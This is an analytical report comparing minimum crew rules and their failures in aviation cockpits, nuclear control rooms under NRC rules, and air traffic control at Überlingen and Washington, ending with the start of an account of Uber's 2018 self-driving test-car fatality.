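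The calculation starts from an acceptable risk of one fatal accident in 10 million flying hours. Pilot failure should account for no more than a tenth of that risk, and medical incapacitation for no more than a tenth of pilot failures, which leaves one fatal accident in a billion hours. Critical phases such as landing make up at most a tenth of a flight, so if incapacitation is dangerous only then, the permitted rate rises to one in 100 million hours. The manual also assumes that a second pilot will fail to take over at most once in 100 cases, which raises the rate to one in a million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, so the annual limit is about 1 per cent.

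Having a second pilot therefore makes the permitted risk 100 times higher. In simulator studies, the second pilot failed to take over in only 0.25 per cent of cases, so the assumption is cautious when a pilot physically collapses, but it does not hold when a pilot is trying to crash. BEA argued that the target for dangerous mental disorders should be at least 100 times stricter, or 0.01 per cent a year, and doubted that medical screening could achieve it.

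The 1 per cent figure is a limit, not a measured rate of incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues report that the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among commercial pilots aged 55 to 65 is in the order of one in a million. They do not state the unit, but if they mean per hour, the oldest pilots are close to the limit under the 1 per cent rule. They also report that periodic medical examinations cannot predict more than half of all incapacitations, so better screening alone could not replace the second pilot.

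This figure excludes fatigue, the type of incapacitation or impairment that European pilots mentioned most often in an online survey for the same research project. Many had fallen asleep, seen a colleague do so, or routinely performed worse because they were tired. BEA found that existing data did not accurately reflect in-flight incapacitation, especially from mental illness, partly because people are reluctant to report it.

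### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which two pilots take off and land together but take turns flying alone in cruise while the other sleeps. They want to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which now carry extra pilots so that crew members can rest. A more ambitious proposal, "single-pilot operations", would have one pilot fly the whole way.

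The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated, and that new systems, procedures and training could make up for having only one pilot at the controls. These might include help from the ground, monitors that detect an incapacitated pilot, and automation that keeps the aircraft stable until the resting pilot takes over.

EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to test whether such flights could be as safe as ordinary ones, much like the equivalence test for American freight trains. The researchers listed the tasks and emergencies that two-pilot crews handle and asked how each would change for a lone pilot. They drew on published studies, industry interviews, the pilot survey and two experiments in realistic simulators. One experiment used an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), and the other used an A350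 simulator to study normal flying and failures. One pilot was away from the controls for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and catch up, compared with the 45-minute nap that European guidance allows today.

#### Detecting incapacitation

Rutten and colleagues cite an older simulation in which the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice subtle incapacitation. They treat this as the performance a monitoring system must match, and they found no equipment that could. Cameras and eye trackers may fail in poor light or when a pilot wears sunglasses. Pilots would probably reject more intrusive sensors, such as those that record brain activity. Software could look for illogical control inputs, but a pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch anything for long periods. A device that requires a regular response, like the alerter on a locomotive,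 would detect that a pilot had collapsed, but could raise false alarms or interrupt other tasks.

A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. This would reveal a collapse, but perhaps not confusion, and the check could come almost 15 minutes after the problem began. Cargo flights without cabin crew could not do this. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), an article first published in an aerospace medicine journal, also found that suitable sensors were unavailable or not reliable enough. It called for a new approach to medical risk because the current one treats having two pilots in the cockpit as a main safeguard.

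#### Fatigue and waking up

Four in five crews in the A320 simulator reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Being alone may itself add to the fatigue, but the researchers found no good evidence on how hours of solitude affect a pilot. The experiment also had few participants.

Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a rest period short. This is limited reassurance, because the pilot who had been sleeping was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, although for less than three minutes. Crews also said they found it difficult to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

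A procedure could bar a newly woken pilot from flying or making decisions for a fixed period, but most participants found this difficult to follow. Some called it unrealistic, especially when the captain was the one waking up. Pilots are least likely to obey the procedure in an emergency, when it would be most useful.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure is a common-cause failure because it could disable both pilots. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, realise what was happening and put on a mask. The researchers could not say whether this was feasible.

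Toilet breaks are a more ordinary obstacle. Healthy pilots average slightly more than two hours between breaks, less than the 150 minutes in the experiment. A lone pilot who could not wait would have to leave the controls to a colleague who might still be groggy.

#### Workload and cross-checking

Pilots flying alone in normal conditions rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Workload could become high during a complex failure, though this varied widely between crews. In a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, pilots who woke their colleague early had less work than those who waited. Good judgement about when to ask for help could therefore make the arrangement safer, but the lone pilot must decide without a colleague's advice.

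One of the lone pilots facing a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. One case is not enough to estimate how often this would happen, and experiments on automation bias in crews have found that a second pilot does not catch every error. But this type of error is hard to prevent with automation. Software can check predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for having a colleague check decisions in general.

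### Manufacturers, unions and the regulator

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not prove the concept unsafe. Manufacturers had not given them details of several planned systems, including those for monitoring pilots and briefing a pilot who has just woken, so the researchers could not estimate how well these would work. The companies that want the change hold the missing information, so the burden of resolving that uncertainty falls on them.

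Their finding applies to flights with a second pilot asleep on board. With only one pilot on board, there would be nobody to wake, and automation or people on the ground would have to land the aircraft if that pilot collapsed. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) cover that proposal separately in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, which is only a preliminary identification of its risks.

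Pilot unions oppose both proposals. ALPA considers flying with fewer than two pilots an unacceptable risk. Cleared to Dream's *Reduced Crew Operations*, a white paper from the American pilots' union, estimates that 99.9994 per cent of malfunctions in which pilots intervene do not end in an accident, and credits this to teams of at least two pilots. The figure shows that crews deal with faults successfully, but not how much the second pilot contributes, because it includes no comparable single-pilot flights.

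The European Cockpit Association says the purpose of letting pilots sleep in turns is to stretch the legal limits on their working hours. The EASA-commissioned study gives this economic argument some support. It predicted no significant savings if the limits stayed the same, but noted that longer permitted duty periods could change the result. Unions also have jobs to protect, but the doubts about monitoring and cross-checking do not depend on their evidence.

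After the study appeared in June 2025, EASA paused its work on rules for reduced crews. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reported that, before resuming, the agency wanted cockpit systems that could manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide autonomous backup. According to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*, Airbus was expected to continue its research and development.

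EASA's May 2026 recommendation is another obstacle, because having one pilot fly alone for two hours in cruise would go against it unless another authorised person stayed in the cockpit. On a passenger flight, that person could be a flight attendant, but a flight attendant could not check the pilot's decisions or fly the aircraft.

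## Nuclear control rooms: from a staffing table to a staffing analysis

American regulators set the minimum crew of a nuclear control room with a table they wrote after Three Mile Island, the country's worst reactor accident. For new designs, a company can now propose its own crew size and defend it with an analysis and simulator tests. NuScale Power, a reactor company, did this successfully for a crew of three running twelve small reactors. Aircraft manufacturers have so far failed to make a similar case for having only one pilot at the controls during cruise.

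### Three Mile Island and the technical advisor

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They concluded from other readings that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

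The NRC's *Issue 134 Rule Degree and Experience Requirement* identifies human error as a major contributor to the accident. The operators were at their posts but misunderstood the state of the plant, and another operator with the same training, looking at the same panel, might have made the same mistake. NRC and industry studies concluded that crews had to get better at recognising, diagnosing and handling abnormal events.

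The NRC's quickest staffing change was to require every plant to have a new crew member, the shift technical advisor, on duty by 1 January 1980. According to the NRC's *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021), a briefing paper for the agency's commissioners, the advisor needed a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves in an accident. Advisors counsel the shift supervisor during abnormal events. Under the original guidance they had no part in "manipulation of controls or command of operations", so they could think about the event while others operated the plant.

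The NRC meant the post to be temporary. It could end once senior operators were better qualified and control rooms had better displays, but the agency never defined how much better either had to be. Both improved. Operators trained more on simulators, and new emergency procedures let them respond to readings without first diagnosing the fault.

In 1985 the NRC let plants combine the advisor's job with a senior operator's, and said it preferred this arrangement. Four years later it praised the post for its "independent engineering and accident assessment capability", although an advisor who also supervises the shift has little independence from it. In 2021 every operating power reactor in the country still had an advisor on shift, as a separate person or in the combined role.

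### The 1983 table

The NRC also set minimum numbers. It published its staffing rule on 11 July 1983, with effect from 1 January 1984, according to the NRC's *Task HF1*. The rule, section 50.54(m) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, recognises two kinds of licence. An operator may work the reactor's controls, and a senior operator may also direct other operators. NuScale Power (2021) published the NRC's evaluation of its staffing plan together with the plan itself, and the evaluation explains how the rule works:

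- At the controls, there must be one licensed person for each reactor that contains fuel, so one for one reactor, two for two and three for three.
- In the control room, there must also be a senior operator while a reactor is operating. One senior operator can cover two reactors that share a room.
- On site, a senior operator must have responsibility for the whole plant, and the table sets the total number of operators and senior operators on the shift.
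- While workers move fuel in or out of a reactor, an additional senior operator must supervise them and do nothing else.

The table has no entry for more than two reactors in a single control room. A footnote suggests two senior operators and four operators for three reactors, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the expert panel that advises the NRC. That is one operator per reactor plus one extra, with the two senior operators shared among all three. The rule therefore requires another operator for each reactor added to the room.

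Nuclear plants seem to have adopted the federal minimum instead of working out how many operators they needed. A Brookhaven National Laboratory study, summarised in the NRC's *Issue 175*, found that plants used no systematic method to set staffing levels, although such methods existed. At every plant surveyed, the formal requirement for licensed operators matched the federal minimum.

### Twelve reactors in one room

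NuScale designed a plant in which up to 12 small reactors, or modules, share one control room. Passive safety features cool each module through natural forces such as gravity and convection. The NRC accepted that, in the accidents the plant must be designed to withstand, these features would keep a module safe for at least 72 hours without operator action.

Under the 1983 rule, such a plant would need up to 12 people at the controls. NuScale proposed a crew of six in 2015 and tested it in August 2016. After reviewing the results, it tested a crew of three in May 2019.

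The NRC already had a procedure for requests like this. *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) describes it. The agency asks whether safety with the proposed crew would be comparable to safety under the rule. This is an equivalence test, like the one for one-person freight trains, but a reactor company can try to pass it with simulated accidents instead of years of accident records.

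#### The task analysis

NuScale listed the tasks operators would perform and, for each, the knowledge required, the time available, the time taken and the workload added. It then assigned the tasks to posts and revised the crew as the design developed.

NuScale used the same analysis to argue for removing the technical advisor. After revisions, the advisor's list had 27 tasks. Two were routine notifications that could wait, and eight concerned the emergency plan, for which the crew would have help from a wider response team. The control room supervisor also performed the other 17, which were oversight tasks, so NuScale reasoned that leaving them to the supervisor alone would add no significant work. NuScale was probably right about workload, but it treated the overlap as waste, even though the advisor's purpose was to do some of the supervisor's thinking a second time.

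#### The simulator tests

NuScale built its scenarios around the hardest conditions it could identify: accidents in which several safety systems fail and operators must add water, events that affect several modules, and failures of automation. A computer randomly picked high-workload tasks to form a starting list of events.

In one scenario, the crew faced core damage that it could not prevent. In another, a severe accident on one module coincided with a problem on a second. In the third, a common-cause event affected every module at once, and the crew had to shut them all down by hand, though without time pressure.

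Two three-person crews each ran all three scenarios. To pass, they had to complete the required tasks within set times. Observers watched each run, and the operators answered questions about the state of the plant and rated their workload from 0 to 100 on the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. A high workload rating prompted NuScale to look more closely at what had happened, but did not mean automatic failure.

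Both crews finished every timed task within its limit. Average workload was 21 for the first reactor operator, 13 for the second and 18 for the supervisor. The highest single rating, 80, came from a supervisor in the scenario with unavoidable core damage. Scores on the questions about the plant averaged 97 per cent.

These results are good evidence that the work would not overwhelm three people, but with only six runs, they are weak evidence about rare mistakes. A crew with a one in ten chance of failing each run would still pass all six more than half the time.

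The closest thing to a comparison with a larger crew came from practice runs in which the 2019 crews repeated the 2016 scenarios. Their times, workload and awareness were broadly similar to those of the six-person crews, though NuScale had improved the displays by then.

Each test run also began with all three operators in the control room, whereas the plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on the site. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale Power replied that two people could start stabilising the plant and that there would be ample time for the rest. The NRC agreed and did not ask for another test.

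#### What the NRC approved

On 26 May 2021 the NRC approved a minimum of two senior operators and one operator for up to 12 modules, with no technical advisor. One of the senior operators serves as both shift manager and control room supervisor.

The approval requires the plant to handle any accident within its design basis, meaning any it is designed to withstand, without relying on operator action. For worse accidents, the design may have only two important operator actions, both simple enough for one person to perform from the control room. The plant must also keep the displays that link alarms directly to the right procedures. It needs other staff, besides the three licensed operators, to handle refuelling, firefighting and emergency calls to outside agencies.

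A company that wants to run such a plant must still apply for an exemption and show that it meets these conditions. NuScale tested a design with 50-megawatt modules while planning larger ones. If a larger module gave operators more to do, the company would have to justify the crew again.

### The case for an independent observer

The Advisory Committee supported the smaller crew, but called it a "major departure" from decades of practice and a possible precedent. It wanted an independent engineer to join the crew during the first start-up and stay until operators had experience running several modules. It also warned that operators might trust the computer displays too much, a form of automation bias, and recommended drills in which the displays fail partially and confusingly.

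In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, committee member Dennis Bley accepted the decision only for NuScale. He argued that the NRC had addressed the advisor's workload and education, but not the value of an observer who does not take part. In the nuclear navy, he had read many incident reports in which senior officers who were only observing gave the crew a hint that helped resolve the problem. When those officers took over the controls, the response often broke down.

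Training can also mislead every member of a crew in the same way. During a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in 2010, operators did not recognise that the reactor was cooling too quickly, which they attributed to simulator training on a similar event. NuScale's second senior operator can advise the supervisor but has the same training and belongs to the same crew, so their errors may be highly dependent on each other.

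Bley's most direct evidence is an experiment on where the advisor should sit, run at the Halden Project, a research programme in Norway. Researchers placed the advisor at the supervisor's desk, at an adjacent desk with separate displays, or in another room with displays. They observed groupthink, in which members of a group stop questioning a shared view, when the advisor sat at either desk but not when the advisor was in the other room. Crews preferred to have the advisor in the control room, where supervisors often used the advisor as an extra operator. A rule that counted people in the control room would therefore favour the arrangements that produced groupthink.

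NRC staff discounted the experiment because the groupthink had caused no harm. Bley said the lack of harm was luck. He compared the staff's reasoning to that of the managers and engineers who, before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, took a partly eroded seal on earlier flights as a sign that they still had a safety margin. He is right that a few harmless simulator runs do not show that groupthink is safe. But the experiment cannot show how many accidents an advisor in another room would prevent, because it only showed how crews reasoned.

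The main reply to these objections is that passive safety gives people time. A NuScale crew that cannot tell what is wrong with one module can shut it down, leave it to cool by itself, attend to the others and call an engineer. Bley accepted the plan largely because operators can set a troubled module aside so easily.

Extra time is most useful to a crew that knows something is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island were confident in a wrong diagnosis, so more time would have helped them only if something had made them question it. NuScale's design reduces this problem by making inaction safe in some accidents. In the most demanding case beyond the design basis, however, operators would have about 90 minutes to add water. NuScale considers this case extremely unlikely, and the argument for a crew of three depends partly on that estimate.

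### Part 53

On 30 March 2026 the NRC published Part 53 of title 10, a general licensing rule for new reactors that includes analysis-based staffing, and it took effect on 29 April. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported that the NRC finished the rule more than a year before the deadline in a 2019 law. The rule is optional, as Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains, and companies can still use the older Parts 50 and 52, where the 1983 table applies.

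Section 53.730 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, contains the main staffing duties. An applicant must identify the functions that keep the reactor safe and assign each one to people, automation or physical features of the plant. The applicant must also design the controls and displays according to current knowledge of how people work with equipment. The displays must show directly whether relief valves are open or closed, which is information that operators lacked at Three Mile Island.

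The applicant then proposes the number, positions and qualifications of its operators and supports the proposal with human factors analysis. The NRC approves the staffing plan as part of the plant's operating licence.

These sections require a crew "sufficient to ensure that plant safety functions will be maintained". They contain no staffing table, and they do not require the crew to be as safe as the one the old table would have required. This suits new designs that have no conventional counterpart, but it leaves reviewers without a standard crew to help them judge whether a proposed crew is too small.

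The Advisory Committee may also review fewer cases. According to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, Executive Order 14300 directed that the committee review only "novel or noteworthy" issues. A very small crew might no longer count as novel once the NRC has approved several.

Part 53 does not require a separate technical advisor either. The plan must explain how someone who knows the plant, and has a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence, will be available to the crew in all conditions. An engineer on call can help a crew that realises it is in trouble, but the observer Bley had in mind would also help a crew that has not yet realised it.

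#### Plants without traditionally licensed operators

The Code of Federal Regulations' *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides Part 53 plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent" plant needs traditionally licensed operators and senior operators. A "self-reliant" plant may instead use "generally licensed" operators, whom the company trains and examines under NRC-approved programmes.

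A plant counts as self-reliant only if the NRC finds that its design meets five criteria. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the example of a plant that does not rely on people to carry out core safety functions.

The staffing plan for even a self-reliant plant must provide enough operators to monitor the fuelled reactors continually and to ensure that someone is always responsible for the plant. Section 53.730 does not set a minimum number.

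#### Remote and automatic operation

The 1983 rule requires people "at the controls". Section 53.730 requires that operators be able to shut the reactor down immediately "from their location", without stating where that must be. At self-reliant plants, they must also be able to receive operating data, send out maintenance staff promptly and carry out their part of the emergency plan. This wording could allow an operator to work from another building or town, but the NRC would have to approve the staffing plan. That plan must also cover work such as firefighting and security, much of which people have to do on site.

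Part 53 also allows some automatic operation. Normally, only a licensed person may work the controls, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* lets a reactor adjust its output automatically to match outside demand. An operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system must be able to refuse unsafe requests immediately, so software alone can meet this requirement.

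In an emergency, a plant may break the terms of its licence if public safety requires it and no permitted action would do as well. A senior operator or a generally licensed operator must approve the step first, and the regulation does not give this power to software. This role differs from catching errors or sharing work because it requires the authority to decide that the rules no longer fit the situation.

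### Enforcement

The 1983 requirements are a condition of every power reactor's operating licence, so a company that leaves a required post empty breaches its licence. The NRC's resident inspectors, who are based at the plants, check compliance.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a breach at the Byron plant in Illinois on 14 October 1993, when one reactor was shut down and the other was at full power. The senior operator in charge of the shared control room handed over to a colleague and left on a routine tour. The colleague, now the only senior operator in the room, left to investigate an equipment problem, and for about 22 minutes nobody with a senior licence was there. The remaining operators noticed only when a worker contacted the control room and asked for the senior operator.

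Standard licence terms allow a shift to be short-staffed for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, provided the plant acts immediately to fill the gap. Byron, by contrast, had senior operators on duty but not in the required place, so an inspector who checked only the shift roster would have missed the problem.

An operator can also be in the right place but unfit for work. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore sets conditions on each operator's individual licence, including regular requalification, a medical examination every two years and a ban on drinking alcohol in the plant's protected area. These conditions make unfitness on duty less likely, but they cannot show whether a healthy, sober operator is still paying attention.

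Under Part 53, a company must maintain the crew in its approved plan until it has permanently shut the plant down and removed the fuel. Besides counting the crew, inspectors need to know whether the plant still matches the analysis used to set the crew's size. If a three-person crew like NuScale's took on firefighting duties, or lost the displays it had used in the simulator, the evidence that three people were enough would no longer apply.

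## Air traffic control: when the second controller is missing

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by radioing instructions to pilots. A control centre or tower divides this work into positions, each covering part of the traffic, and one controller can take over two positions when traffic is light. One person was covering two positions when a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, and when an airliner and a helicopter collided in Washington in 2025. At the centre handling the Überlingen flights, the second controller was resting in another room, a practice that managers tolerated. In Washington, enough controllers were on duty to staff both positions, but the supervisor saw no need to do so.

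### One controller over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian charter flight from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo flight to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet. A Zurich centre run by the Swiss company Skyguide was controlling both flights. They collided, killing all 71 people on board, including 52 children on their way to a holiday in Spain (Taipei Times, 2004).

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigator's final report, describes the night shift in Zurich. Two controllers and two assistants were on the roster. About 20 minutes before the collision, one controller went to rest in a lounge, where he would normally have stayed until early morning. The other did both controllers' work and some of the duties of the supervisor, who had gone home.

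Technicians were changing how the centre divided its airspace, and their work disabled some of the controller's equipment. The radar was in a fallback mode that did not display visual warnings of conflicts between aircraft. The direct phone lines to neighbouring centres were off, and the backup phone system had a fault. When a delayed Airbus approached the small airport at Friedrichshafen, the controller had to handle it from a second workstation with a different radio frequency and screen scale. For the last five minutes he focused more on the Airbus, partly because he could not reach the airport by phone.

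A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision. He and his colleagues called Zurich 11 times but could not get through.

Forty-three seconds before impact, the Zurich controller told the Russian crew to descend, a minute too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance systems, which were designed to work without a controller, instructed the Boeing to descend and the Russian aircraft to climb. The Russian pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The BFU believed the pilots would have followed the onboard system if the controller had not spoken first.

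### From three controllers to one

Zurich had previously put three controllers on the night shift, so that two could work while the third took a break. Unofficially, the third controller took a longer break when traffic was light. When staff shortages reduced the shift to two, the long breaks continued, leaving one person at work. Managers knew and tolerated this for years.

The Taipei Times described the practice as relaxing a rule that at least two controllers be on duty. But the BFU found no written rules for the night shift beyond the roster, so it was unclear what an inspector could have enforced.

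Zurich had a written procedure for working alone during the day. The supervisor had to check the traffic load frequently, and the controller could get help from the supervisor or from a controller in another sector. At night there was no separate supervisor, and the only other controller was in a lounge beyond calling distance. The BFU thought a controller might also be reluctant to interrupt a colleague's rest. Swiss authorities had questioned even the daytime procedure after two incidents in which aircraft came too close to each other, and the centre had replied that working alone was common in other countries.

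The same controller had allowed two aircraft to get too close in May 2001, also while working alone. Swiss investigators attributed the incident partly to his misjudging the distance needed, and the lack of a second controller made it worse. The company held a 30-minute debriefing and added a scale bar to its radar screens, but the bar was unavailable on the night of the collision.

### Whether a second controller would have helped

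The BFU judged that one controller could generally have handled three aircraft safely, but it thought at least one more should have been working because he had no normal phone service or visual warnings and had a late arrival to handle. The centre's manual required whoever handled an approach to give it unrestricted attention, which he could not do while also controlling the rest of Zurich's airspace.

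A second controller could have taken the Airbus, leaving the first with only the two aircraft in conflict, which one early instruction would have separated. The evidence for a second person is therefore stronger here than at Lac-Mégantic, where investigators did not list crew size as a cause. The BFU's systemic causes included the failure to keep every open workstation staffed and the tolerance of controllers working alone at night. It also blamed unclear international rules on how pilots should respond to collision-avoidance systems.

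The resting controller was little use as a backup because somebody had to call him. The lone controller thought he could cope, and by the time he realised the phones were a serious problem, it was too late to get help. Backup on request works poorly when the person who has to ask for it is too busy to notice that they need it.

An assistant and several technicians were with him, along with two employees whom management had assigned to support the technicians' work. Nobody had told him what those two employees were there to do, and the assistant was neither trained nor authorised to control traffic. Counting everyone in the room would have overstated the redundancy.

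### What the investigators asked Zurich to change

In July 2003 the BFU recommended that the Swiss aviation regulator require at least two controllers "on active duty at all times" in Zurich. It also called for a third controller to handle approaches to Friedrichshafen and a nearby airport, unless another Zurich unit took over that work, and extra controllers to cover breaks. Under this wording, a resting controller would not count towards the minimum. Except for the approach work, the recommendation did not specify what the centre should do if it had too few controllers.

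Skyguide accepted responsibility for its errors in May 2004 and asked for forgiveness. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide also accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management. Initial controller training scheduled from November 2003 covered stress, human error and the value of asking for help, none of which the Zurich controller had studied. In May 2004 the BFU asked the regulator to ensure that Skyguide evaluated how many staff it needed and what qualifications they should have.

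### Combined positions in Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342 collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was flying a charted route that crossed the approach to one of the runways. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

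The airport's tower has one position for aircraft taking off and landing and another for helicopters. Its procedures said the helicopter position "should normally be de-combined", meaning staffed separately, from 10:00 to 21:30 on weekdays. The supervisor could still combine the two after considering factors such as weather, staffing and traffic. On the day of the collision, a separate helicopter controller had worked for only about 80 minutes. One person had covered both positions since 15:40, about five hours before it happened. Investigators could not find out why the positions were combined, because in June 2024 the tower had dropped a requirement to record the reason.

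Five fully certified controllers were on duty, three of them on a break. The supervisor said he had enough people to separate the positions but saw no need. He recalled that the tower was handling "one helicopter at a time", but 90 seconds before the collision the controller was responsible for 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and thought about asking for the positions to be separated, but decided against it after a helicopter left the area.

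The NTSB concluded that combining the positions had increased the controller's workload and harmed his performance, and that the tower should have separated them. If they had been separate, the helicopter controller would have had five aircraft to watch and the other controller seven.

The investigators said only that the helicopter crew "might have received" a more timely and effective warning from a dedicated controller. They had good reason to be cautious, because a less busy controller's messages could have failed in the same ways as the actual ones. The instructor pilot said he could see the airliner but was probably looking at another aircraft. Radio interference had cut the word "circling" from the first warning, so the crew missed a clue to the airliner's path. Later, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch and blocked part of an instruction to pass behind the airliner.

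Workload probably mattered most in the last 20 seconds. After an automatic alert sounded, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner. The controller should have warned both crews and, where possible, told them how to avoid each other. The NTSB concluded that a standard warning could have let either crew prevent the collision, and noted that asking a question takes less mental effort than composing a warning.

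Two other people in the tower could have spotted the problem. An assistant controller was supposed to watch for conflicts, but she was writing notes about the helicopters. The supervisor had been in that role for nearly two and a half hours without relief, and the investigators thought he was probably less alert as a result. A labour agreement says controllers should not work more than two hours without a break, but it does not cover supervisors.

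Combining positions also has advantages. One controller told investigators that when helicopter traffic was light, working both positions spared him from coordinating with a colleague and gave him a fuller picture of the airspace. However, it is difficult to recognise when traffic is no longer light.

#### How much weight the investigators gave it

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cites the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to review it properly or act on earlier recommendations. It then cites the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid one another, followed by the helicopter crew's failure to do so. The NTSB lists the workload from the combined positions after these, but still as a cause, whereas it lists airline scheduling and the high rate of arrivals only as contributing factors. Its press release, *Systemic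 Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), also leads with airspace design, safety oversight and risk management.

This order seems right. A second controller might have caught this conflict, but the route would have kept bringing helicopters close to landing aircraft, and each crossing would still have depended on someone noticing in time.

### Staffing targets are not minimums

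The Washington tower's authorised staffing is a target for how many people it employs, not how many must be on duty at once. The NTSB found that the tower was below this target on the night of the collision but had enough people on duty and complied with FAA directives. Missing the target therefore did not require the tower to close or reduce traffic. The tower also had set hours for a separate helicopter controller, but these were not binding because the supervisor could combine the positions at his discretion.

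The tower's shortage worsened over the following year, even as its authorised staffing rose:

| Staff at the Washington tower | Authorised, January 2025 | Available to work, January 2025 | Authorised, January 2026 | Available to work, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified controllers | 28 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Operations supervisors | 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

In January 2026 the NTSB recommended that the FAA limit how long supervisors work without relief and make them record why they combine certain positions. It also asked for a risk assessment tool. The NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation to the board, noted that the tower's procedures had given supervisors no such tool.

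Limiting supervisors' hours requires other people to relieve them, and the tower had only three of its eight authorised supervisors available. Recording the reasons for combining positions would show how often staff shortages cause it, but would not prevent it.

### Closing, slowing down or running short

When too few controllers are available, a control centre can close the service, reduce traffic or carry on with fewer people. A train without its required crew can stay in the yard, and American reactor licences set a time limit for filling an unexpected gap. But aircraft already in the air need a controller until they land, so the centre has to plan any closure. Reducing traffic delays passengers immediately, whereas working short-staffed often has no visible effect that night. Working short-staffed is therefore the easiest choice unless a rule requires one of the others.

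Zurich could have kept both controllers at work until the technicians finished, or arranged for another unit to handle the Friedrichshafen approach. But the company's risk managers did not know about the technical work, so they could not assess what staffing or precautions it required.

In Washington, the people who directed aircraft towards the airport had already asked the FAA in May 2023 to cut the maximum arrival rate for one common runway arrangement in good weather from 36 an hour to 32. One reason was that airlines were using larger aircraft, which put more demand on the main runway. The tower's operations manager told the NTSB that district management had called the request "too political".

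On the night of the collision, the tower had asked for at least four miles between arriving aircraft, but nine of the previous 16 arrivals were closer than that. Aircraft were also waiting to take off from the main runway, so the controller asked flight 5342 to use another one, which took it across the helicopter route. The heavy traffic added to his workload and helped create the conflict he had to manage.

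Pilots also had reasons to avoid delay. Radar separation would have kept the airliner and helicopter at least one and a half miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, but no fixed distance applied once a pilot agreed to keep clear of another aircraft by sight. An Army instructor admitted that he had sometimes asked to do this before he could see the other aircraft, because he might otherwise have had to wait.

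In February 2025 the FAA cut the arrival rate to 30 an hour, below the 32 requested in 2023. The following month it removed the relevant section of the helicopter route and restricted the use of some runways during certain helicopter flights. These measures reduce controllers' workload, so they can help even while the tower is short of staff. The NTSB also wants a rule to stop airlines from scheduling more flights than an airport can handle.

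Requiring at least two controllers on duty would not have changed anything in Washington, where five were on duty. A more useful rule would set a traffic level at which the supervisor must separate the positions or make helicopters wait. A supervisor who had to count the helicopters would have found five rather than one, although the number of aircraft is only a rough measure of workload because some need far more attention than others.

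## Driverless cars: from the second test driver to remote staff

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat alone in the car, ready to take over if the software failed. Until the previous autumn, Uber's test cars had carried two people under the company's own protocol. Uber called its removal of the second person an operational decision.

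In the two-person crew, the operator in the driver's seat watched the road while a colleague in the passenger seat followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one operator, after fitting a tablet that made note-taking simpler. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

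The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking, to guard against false alarms and let the operator take over. By then the car could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the impact.

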